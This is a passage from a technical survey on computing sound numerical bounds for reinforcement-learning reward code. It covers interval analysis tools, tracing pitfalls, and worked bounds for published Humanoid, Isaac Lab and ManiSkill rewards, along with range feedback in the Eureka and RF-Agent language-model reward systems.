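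The paper proves that this process reaches a sound rule after finitely many steps if every step improves the score by a fixed amount. The model may not find such an improvement, so the system stops after a set number of attempts and returns its best unsound rule, marked as a failure. On HardSigmoid, a function made of three straight pieces, GPT-5 found a sound rule without any counterexamples.

Reward code uses curved functions such as exp and tanh, which the automatic proof does not cover. ProveSound relies on the SMT solver Z3 and can't directly check rules for GELU, ELU and the sigmoid, three curved functions from neural networks, so Gu and colleagues checked them by hand. Their description of the GELU rule wrongly calls GELU monotonic and takes the interval bounds from the endpoints. GELU(−3) is about −0.004, GELU(−0.75) is about −0.170, and GELU(0) is 0. On [−3, 0], a rule that used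 only the endpoints would return about [−0.004, 0] and miss most of the function's values. Random tests on this interval would expose the error almost immediately.

A sound rule can also be too loose to be useful. With the generated rules, Gu and colleagues certified 94% of the test images for a small GELU network, but only 14% for an ELU network of the same size. For negative inputs, the ELU rule's lower bound is the constant −1, which is far from the true value when the input is near 0.

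### Analysing the source code

An analyzer can read the C source of compiled functions instead of summarizing them. Mopsa does this for Python programs that call C. It follows the program across both languages and tracks their numeric values in the same abstract domain.

This matters when a Python loop changes a number stored in C. In an example by Monat and colleagues, a Python loop runs up to 100 times and adds 1 to a C counter each time. As in the effort loop, intervals lose the upper limit, so Mopsa reports a possible overflow. Octagons keep the limit by relating the counter to the loop variable. But they were too slow for real libraries, so Mopsa uses intervals by default.

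Monat and colleagues tested Mopsa on the test suites of six libraries with up to 5,800 lines of Python and C. It analyzed each library in less than five minutes and ruled out most possible run-time errors, including between 80% and nearly 100% of those it checked for in the C code. The tests of one library, which generates random textures, contain 21 assertions that the result of a nonlinear calculation lies in [−1, 1]. Checking these assertions was the task closest to bounding a reward, and Mopsa proved none of them.

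Analyzers also still can't handle much of Python. *An Executable Structural Operational Formal Semantics for Python* (2021) ran Mopsa on 536 small test programs. It passed 138, failed 106 and couldn't finish the other 292. The failures may only reflect imprecise analysis, but the unfinished tests show how many language features Mopsa didn't support at the time. *Try-Mopsa* (2025) still lists only Python, C and a toy language as supported. The study of C libraries included no programs that depend on NumPy, which most reward code needs, and a physics engine is far larger than the libraries it did include. *CHARON* (2025), a more recent analysis of scripting languages and their C extensions, checks for security flaws instead of computing numerical ranges.

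RANUM analyzes the graph of a neural network instead of its source code. Each node in the graph is one operation on arrays. RANUM computes an interval for every node and reports a possible defect if an operation could receive an invalid input. The same check would find the arccos of a number above 1 in reward code, but the code would first have to be converted into a graph.

### Tracing the computation

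A *tracer* builds such a graph by calling the reward function with special objects in place of the inputs and recording every numerical operation on them. The tool then bounds the result of each operation in the graph. The tracer can handle helper functions, classes and loops with a fixed number of iterations, because it records only the arithmetic they perform.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) provides auto_LiRPA, a library for PyTorch. The library applies linear relaxation, the method that GEAR uses, to general graphs of operations, working either forward from the inputs or backward from the output. The paper proves that the backward bounds are sound for the graph.

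JAX, a numerical library from Google DeepMind, has similar tools. One is *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024), which traces a function and replaces each basic operation with its interval rule. It also offers mean-value forms. For x + y + 2xy with both variables in [−0.1, 0.1], the interval rules give [−0.22, 0.22] and the mean-value forms give [−0.24, 0.24], while the true range is [−0.18, 0.22]. The tool doesn't account for rounding errors, so its bounds aren't strictly sound and need a small safety margin.

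Tracing can make the dependency problem better or worse. A traced vector norm appears in the graph as squares, a sum and a root, so the analyzer can track how the norm depends on the components. But tracing can also replace a function that has a good bounding rule with simpler operations. *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (2022) gives the example of softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), which JAX records as separate operations. Bounding the exponential and then the logarithm gives weaker polynomial bounds than the known rule for softplus, so the paper's tool searches the graph for this pattern and applies that rule.

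The graph may also leave out part of the reward function. An ordinary trace follows a single run, so it contains only the branches taken in that run. Suppose the height term uses if statements and the tracer runs the code with z = 1. Neither penalty applies, so the graph has no penalties, and the computed range is too narrow for the input box:

| Height in the traced run | Computed height term | Computed reward range |
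|---|---|---|
| z = 1 | [0, 0] | [−0.575, 2.144] |
| z = 0.5 | [−1, −1] | [−1.575, 1.144] |
| All branches included | [−1, 0] | [−1.575, 2.144] |

Python's built-in `min` and `max` also contain a hidden branch. If the code computes the contact term as `-min(max(F, 0), 0.5)` and F is 3 in the traced run, the result is the constant −0.5. The graph no longer contains F, so the analysis applies the full contact penalty in every case.

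The same error can happen without a branch. If the reward function reads F from a simulator object instead of receiving it as an argument, the tracer may store the current value as a constant. With F = 0.2, the contact term's computed range would be [−0.2, −0.2]. A source-code analyzer would assign top to F and return the correct range, [−0.5, 0]. The programmer can avoid the error by passing every simulator value to the reward function as an argument.

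For branches, the programmer can use `where`, which puts both alternatives into the graph. JAX partly enforces this, because its tracer stops with an error if an ordinary if statement tests a traced value. PyTorch's classic tracer only prints a warning and records one branch. A tool could also trace the function several times and check that the runs cover the whole input box. For the height term, runs at z = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would be enough, since each covers a different part of the range of z.

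Reward code for thousands of parallel robots uses array operations and masks instead of if statements, so tracing suits it well. Analyzing the source is safer for reward code with many ordinary branches, provided the analysis has summaries for the library functions the code calls.

### Restricting the language

If a language model writes the code, the designer can limit in advance which functions it may call. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) allow only NumPy and Python's `math` module in controllers for a simulated steel mill. Each controller decides how much to flatten a slab in each pass, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The researchers audited all 174 controllers with static checks on the code, interval analysis, proofs by Z3 and tests on 207 inputs, which took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller. Z3 proved three safety properties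 for every controller, including that it never rolls the steel thinner than the target.

These programs are controllers, not reward functions, but the same restriction would work for reward code. It rules out calls to arbitrary compiled code, so a tool needs summaries only for a known list of functions.

Even with all of NumPy allowed, the audit couldn't translate many operations for Z3, such as `np.where`, `np.argmin` and array indexing. The programs could also define their own helper functions, which the translator couldn't follow. The audit therefore had to rely on tests for all 174 controllers to check one property, that a thicker slab gets a larger reduction. An earlier version had produced invalid proofs of this property for 63 of them, because the translator kept a variable's old value when it couldn't translate a new assignment. For the best controller, the reduction it analyzed was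 always 0. The corrected version treats the variable as unknown, which is the same as assigning top.

A stricter rule would let generated reward code call only functions for which the analyzer has a sound summary. It could also require the code to take all simulator values as arguments and to clip those without known limits. The running example would need little change, since it uses only basic arithmetic, comparisons, exp, a square root and a clip.

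## Bounds computed for published reward functions

For each term in the running example, the table below lists the widest range that a simple analysis returns, the best range, and the technique that narrows the first to the second.

| Term | Crudest bound | Cause | Best bound | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | [0, 3.5·10⁶²] | ordinary multiplication for the square | [0, 1] | squaring rule |
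| Effort | [−∞, ∞] | ordinary multiplication, widening in the loop | [−0.272, 0] | squaring rule, unrolling |
| Progress | [−50, 50] | no link between the two distances | [−0.25, 0.25] | octagon with the 0.05 limit |
| Height | [−2, 0] | early join of the first test | [−1, 0] | trace partitioning |
| Direction | [0.354, 1.414] | two uses of x | [0.447, 0.894] | rewriting to use x once |
| Contact | [−∞, ∞] | no summary for `np.clip` | [−0.5, 0] | exact rule for clipping |
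| **Reward** | **[−∞, ∞]** | | **[−1.575, 2.144]** | |

The repairs differ greatly in how much they improve the total:

| Techniques in use | Range of the reward |
|---|---|
| Squaring rule, unrolling and the clipping rule | [−52.418, 52.414] |
| … and the 0.05 limit | [−2.668, 2.664] |
| … and trace partitioning | [−1.668, 2.664] |
| … and the rewritten direction term | [−1.575, 2.144] |

The range in the first row is about 101 points too wide, and the progress term accounts for 99.5 of them. Tightening the direction term would remove only 0.6 points and would require a clever rewrite.

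Published reward functions have similar terms. The following bounds on three of them are original calculations from published formulas, source code and weights. The projects have not published or checked them.

### Humanoid-v5 in Gymnasium

Gymnasium is a widely used library of test environments for reinforcement learning. In its *Humanoid* environment, a robot with two legs and two arms should walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. At each step, the robot gets 1.25 times its forward speed, plus 5 points if its torso is between 1 and 2 metres high. The code subtracts a control cost, which is 0.1 times the sum of the squared actions, and a contact cost, which depends on the forces on the robot's body.

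The environment declares a range for each action and each observation. The seventeen actions lie in [−0.4, 0.4], so the control cost is the effort term of the running example. All 348 observations have infinite limits, so their ranges don't help bound the reward. The observations also leave out the robot's forward position by default, although the reward code uses it to compute the speed. An input box therefore needs a range for each variable the reward code reads, and these may differ from the variables the policy observes.

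| Term | Range without a speed limit | Range for speeds up to 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy reward | [0, 5] | [0, 5] |
| Forward reward | [−∞, ∞] | [−12.5, 12.5] |
| Control cost, subtracted | [−0.272, 0] | [−0.272, 0] |
| Contact cost, subtracted | [−10, 0] | [−10, 0] |
| **Total** | **[−∞, ∞]** | **[−22.772, 17.5]** |

For a speed limit of V m/s, the upper bound on the reward per step is 5 + 1.25·V. The designers weighted speed against safety so that a robot has to run at 4 m/s to get as much reward from its speed as from staying upright. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is at most 1,750 for speeds up to 10 m/s, which is roughly a sprinter's speed.

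The bound assumes that the simulator keeps speeds within the limit. If two simulated bodies overlap, for example, the contact forces may push them apart at a higher speed, and the bound wouldn't cover that step. A programmer who wants a guarantee can clip the speed in the reward code.

The limit has to be on speed, because limits on position give a much looser bound on the reward. The code computes speed as the change in position divided by the time between actions, which is 0.015 seconds. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds, so a robot that starts near 0 and never exceeds 10 m/s stays within about 150 metres of 0. If the input box has both positions in [−150, 150], their difference can be as large as 300 metres, and interval arithmetic bounds the forward reward by ±25,000. An octagon that limits the difference to 0.15 metres per step gives ±12.5.

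The contact cost is harder to bound from the documentation, which gives two accounts of where its default upper limit of 10 applies. According to the formula, the code limits the squared force to 10 and then multiplies it by the weight, 5·10⁻⁷. The contact cost could never exceed 0.000005, which it would reach at a force of only about 3.2. According to the table of arguments, the limit applies to the contact cost itself, which would reach 10 at a force of about 4,470. The bound of −22.772 covers both readings. Under the formula alone, the lower bound would be about −12.772, and the contact cost would be too small to influence training. An analyzer that reads the source code would not have this problem, because the code shows whether the limit or the weight is applied first.

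Ranges can also reveal a mistake that Gymnasium's developers corrected in this version. Earlier versions gave the healthy reward at every step, even if the robot was unhealthy, so the term's range was [5, 5] instead of [0, 5]. A single-number range is a clear warning if the designer intended the term to depend on the robot's state.

MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Humanoid* splits the reward into two parts, one for running forward and one for the control cost, and declares infinite limits for both. Infinite limits make sense for the speed, but the library could declare finite limits for the control cost, because the squares of the seventeen actions never add up to more than 2.72.

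### Velocity tracking in Isaac Lab

Isaac Lab is a framework for training robots in NVIDIA's simulator. In its velocity-tracking tasks, a robot gets commands to move and turn at certain speeds. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* contains the reward terms, and each task assigns weights to the ones it uses.

The two tracking rewards have the form exp(−error/std²), where the error is a squared difference in speed and std sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. Like the speed term in the running example, each lies in [0, 1] for any speeds. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces the configuration for the humanoid robot H1. Both tracking terms there have a weight of 1 and an std of 0.5, so together they contribute at most 2 per step.

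Most of the penalties are squared terms with no upper limit. To compare them, the next table combines Isaac Lab's formulas with weights from MotrixLab's *Unitree GO1 Locomotion*, a similar task for a four-legged robot with twelve joints. The two libraries may define some terms differently, so the totals illustrate this type of reward rather than give exact values for either library. The limits in the fourth column are assumptions. The table leaves out MotrixLab's reward for the time a foot spends in the air and its penalties for hip and calf positions.

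| Term | Weight | Range without limits | Assumed limit | Range with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, horizontal velocity | 1.0 | [0, 1] | none | [0, 1] |
| Tracking, turning rate | 0.5 | [0, 0.5] | none | [0, 0.5] |
| Vertical speed, squared | −2.0 | [−∞, 0] | 2 m/s | [−8, 0] |
| Roll and pitch rates, squared | −0.05 | [−∞, 0] | 10 rad/s each | [−10, 0] |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00001 | [−∞, 0] | 30 N·m each | [−0.108, 0] |
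| Joint accelerations, squared | −2.5·10⁻⁷ | [−∞, 0] | 2,000 rad/s² each | [−12, 0] |
| Change in actions, squared | −0.001 | [−∞, 0] | actions in [−1, 1] | [−0.048, 0] |
| **Total** | | **[−∞, 1.5]** | | **[−30.156, 1.5]** |

The upper bound can be computed without knowing the physics, but the lower bound depends entirely on it. The weights alone are a poor guide to which penalties matter. The acceleration penalty has by far the smallest weight but the largest possible value, because a joint's acceleration can be in the thousands when a foot hits the ground. The vertical speed penalty also grows quickly. After a free fall of 4 centimetres, the robot moves downward at about 0.89 m/s and loses about 1.57 points, more than it can earn from perfect tracking.

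Isaac Lab also contains penalties with built-in limits. One of them, for joints that move too fast, counts at most 1 rad/s of excess per joint to avoid huge penalties, according to a comment in the code. For twelve joints, the term therefore lies in [0, 12] before weighting. The penalty for large contact forces only replaces negative values with 0, so its range is [0, ∞].

The penalty for joint positions outside their limits adds how far a joint is below its lower limit to how far it is above its upper limit. If the limits are ±1 and the joint can reach ±1.5, each amount lies in [0, 0.5], so interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for the sum. As with the height term, only one of the two amounts can be nonzero at a time, so the true range is [0, 0.5], which trace partitioning finds.

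The tilt penalty is the sum of the squares of two of the three components of the gravity direction in the robot's frame. Each component lies in [−1, 1], so intervals bound the penalty by [0, 2]. If the direction vector has length 1, the true range is [0, 1].

The H1 configuration also subtracts 200 points when an episode ends early, for example because the robot falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, the tracking reward the robot could still earn is at most 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. The penalty is therefore as large as this maximum. If the framework multiplies every term by the length of a time step, all of these bounds shrink by the same factor and the comparison stays the same.

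LeggedGym-Ex uses the same type of tracking reward, with 0.25 in the denominator by default. Its option to replace negative totals with 0 would make the table's lower bound 0, with or without the assumed limits.

### Humanoid tasks in ManiSkill

ManiSkill is another library of simulated robot tasks. Its *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid* defines three tasks (Stand, Walk and Run) adapted from dm_control, a set of control problems by Google DeepMind. The rewards for Stand and Walk multiply several factors instead of adding terms.

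Most of the factors come from a function called `tolerance`. It returns 1 if a quantity lies in a target range and a smaller number outside that range, but never less than 0. The file imports this function from elsewhere, so the analyzer needs either its source or a summary that returns [0, 1]. The reward for Stand is the product of four factors:

| Factor | Full value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | all actions are 0 | [0.8, 1] |
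| Standing | head at least 1.4 metres high | [0, 1] |
| Upright | torso close to vertical | [0, 1] |
| Stillness | no horizontal movement | [0, 1] |

The control factor is (4 + c)/5, where c is an average of `tolerance` values and so lies in [0, 1]. No factor is negative, so multiplying the four lower ends gives the lower bound and multiplying the four upper ends gives the upper bound. The result is [0, 1], even if the simulator's speeds and heights are unbounded. Because the control factor is at least 4/5, effort can reduce the reward by at most 20%.

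Walk replaces the stillness factor with one for forward speed, adds 1 to the product and halves the result, so its range is [0.5, 1]. As with the direction term, the robot gets half a point at every step regardless of its behaviour.

Bounding Walk's reward over parts of the input box shows details that the whole-box range of [0.5, 1] doesn't. The speed factor is 0 when the robot stands still or moves backwards, and it rises steadily with speed to reach 1 at 1 m/s. If the analysis restricts the speed to [−10, 0], the product is [0, 0] and the reward is exactly 0.5. In that part of the box, raising the head or straightening the torso doesn't increase the reward.

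Run has a different structure:

r = 0.1·(5 + 1.25·v − 0.1·Σaᵢ²)

The weights are the same as in Gymnasium's Humanoid, but the 5 points no longer depend on the robot's height and there is no contact cost. The range is infinite without a speed limit. For speeds up to 10 m/s and 21 actions in [−1, 1], it is [−0.96, 1.75]. The method that returns this reward is called `compute_normalized_dense_reward`, as in the other two tasks. A robot that uses little effort gets a reward above 1 at speeds just above 4 m/s, although the name might suggest a maximum of 1.

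Comments can be misleading too. According to the descriptions of all three tasks, the robot fails if its torso leaves the range from 0.7 to 1.0 metres. The code's limits are 0.7 and 2.0 metres, and each episode starts with the torso at 1.3 metres. An input box based on the descriptions would exclude that starting position.

### Inner and outer estimates

A sound upper bound is an *outer estimate* of the largest reward, and the largest reward that a search finds is an *inner estimate*. As in branch and bound, the true maximum lies between the two, and the gap between them is the remaining uncertainty. For the smallest reward, the outer estimate is a sound lower bound and the inner estimate is the smallest reward found. The search can evaluate random inputs, or it can use local search, which starts from one input and repeatedly makes small changes that improve the result.

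A single evaluation of the reward code is often enough to show that an upper bound is exact. For Gymnasium's Humanoid, the analysis computed a bound of 17.5 by combining a speed of 10 m/s, a healthy height, zero torques and zero contact force. These values are compatible, and the reward code returns 17.5 when given them, so the bound is exact for the assumed inputs.

No input reaches the interval bound of 1.414 on the direction term. A local search from x = y = 1.5 starts at 0.707 and climbs to 0.894 at x = 2, y = 1, so the true maximum lies between 0.894 and 1.414. We can't tell from these two values alone whether the bound is loose or the search missed a better input. Splitting the box into 16 pieces lowers the bound to 0.992, and rewriting the term lowers it to 0.894, which confirms that the search found the maximum.

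For a reward with many terms, the designer needs to know which term causes the gap. Let Uᵢ be the upper bound on term i, and let Lᵢ be the largest value that a search finds for that term on its own. Let U be the sum of the bounds Uᵢ and L the largest total that a search finds. Then

U − L = Σ(Uᵢ − Lᵢ) + (ΣLᵢ − L).

The sum on the right contains one gap for each term. The last bracket measures how far the terms are from reaching their best values together.

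For the running example, careful interval arithmetic gives a U of 52.414 and an L of 2.144, so the gap is 50.27. The progress term contributes 49.75 to the gap and the direction term contributes 0.52. The last bracket is 0 because no two terms share a variable.

The opposite happens with exp(−x²) + exp(−(x−1)²). Each term reaches its upper bound of 1, so the gaps for the individual terms are 0. The largest total is about 1.56, so the whole gap of 0.44 is in the last bracket, and a tighter bound on either exponential wouldn't help.

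Sometimes the inner and outer estimates differ because the search misses the maximum. Suppose a local search for the running example's maximum starts with v and c differing by 3. The speed term is then about 2·10⁻¹⁶ and its slope is almost as small, so the search makes no progress on this term. It may still maximize the other terms and return 1.144. The outer estimate is 2.144, and the gap of 1 comes entirely from the speed term. Trying v = c raises the inner estimate to 2.144.

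Random sampling works poorly for terms with many inputs. The effort penalty is 0 when all seventeen actions are 0, but only about one in a million uniform draws of the actions from [−0.4, 0.4] has squares that sum to 0.16 or less. After a million draws, the smallest penalty found would typically still be around 0.016. This error is proportional to the term's weight, and is small here because the weight is small.

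Inner estimates can also come from running the simulator instead of calling the reward code with chosen inputs. The gap then also includes values that the code could return but the simulator never produced, which can expose faults in the simulator. Ant-v2, for example, is an older environment with a four-legged robot whose observations include contact forces. JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, ran 10 million steps with random actions, and all 84 contact observations were 0 at every step. The robot should touch the ground at some point, so this suggests a fault in the simulation. Gymnasium's documentation mentions the same problem for older Humanoid versions with certain releases of the simulator's Python interface.

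A sound bound on the reward code alone would not have revealed this fault, because the analysis would have treated the forces as unconstrained and returned the full range of the contact cost. The observed range, [0, 0], is suspicious only when compared with that full range.

### Ranges seen in training

Systems that write reward functions with language models rely on inner estimates. After each training run, Eureka, described by Ma, Liang and colleagues in *EUREKA* (2023), gives the language model each reward component's values from several points during training, along with the maximum, mean and minimum "values encountered". The prompt advises the model to rescale any component that is much larger than the others.

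The component values are useful. When Ma and colleagues removed them and reported only the task score, the average normalized score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. But the values come only from states the policy visited.

In one example, Eureka's language model wrote a reward for a running humanoid that contained exp(v), where v is the forward speed in metres per second. The largest value in the feedback was 235.50, which corresponds to a constant speed of about 5.5 m/s. At 10 m/s, the term is about 22,026, or 94 times as much. Ma and colleagues note that the feedback averages over many simulated robots, so individual robots may already have exceeded 235.50.

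The reward's other component, exp(h), where h is the height of the torso, stayed between 3.02 and 3.33 in training. In response to the imbalance, the language model replaced exp(v) with exp(v/5), among other changes, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The observed values were enough to find the problem in this case, but only after a full training run. Before any training, interval arithmetic gives upper bounds of 22,026 for exp(v) and 7.4 for exp(h), assuming speeds up to 10 m/s and heights from 0 to 2 metres. For the same speeds, exp(v/5) is at most 7.4.

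For a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation, one reward component was exp(−20·e), where e measures the difference between the object's orientation and the target. The largest value in the feedback was 0.36, but the code returns 1 when the orientations match, which is almost three times as high. Someone who used the observed maximum to weight another component would underestimate how much this one can contribute.

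A computed range would also help to interpret components that never change. Eureka's prompt states that training can't optimize such a component as written and suggests rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. In the humanoid example, an earlier component called `track_reward` was 0 throughout training, so the language model removed it. The observed zeros don't show whether the component could ever have been nonzero. If its computed range was [0, 0], removing it was clearly right. If the range was [0, 1], the code may have been fine and the policy may never have reached a state that earned the reward.

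Some generated rewards are easy to bound. One of the versions that Ma and colleagues print for the robot hand is

r = 0.5·rotation + 0.3·distance − 0.2·spin,

where the components are exponentials with exponents that are never positive, and the spin penalty is 0 below a certain speed. Each component lies in [0, 1], so the reward lies in [−0.2, 0.8] without any limits on the simulator. The code also clips the distance component to [0, 1], and the analysis can report that this clip never has any effect.

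Newer systems have kept this type of feedback. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) organizes the candidates in a tree so that the language model can combine ideas from different branches. This makes better use of earlier results, and RF-Agent outperformed Eureka on average in the paper's experiments. But it takes its feedback format from Eureka, including the "values encountered", so the language model still gets no information about states that no policy has visited.

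In its prompt, RF-Agent recommends scaling rewards to a range such as [0, 1], but warns that wrong bounds might prevent the policy from becoming optimal. This warning doesn't apply to computing a bound, because that leaves the reward unchanged.

Computing ranges would add little computation to these systems. By default, Eureka generates 400 candidates per task, in five runs of five rounds with 16 candidates each. Gao and colleagues allowed each method 80 candidates on simpler tasks and 512 on harder ones, and they name repeated training as a main limitation. Range analysis could flag infinite ranges, constant terms and components thousands of times larger than the rest, and the language model could then correct them before each training run.

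Nobody appears to have tested whether this would lead to better rewards. A filter that rejected every candidate with a wide range could reject rewards that work, because exp(v) had a huge range and still trained a humanoid to run. It would be safer to give the language model the computed range of each component and the range seen in training.
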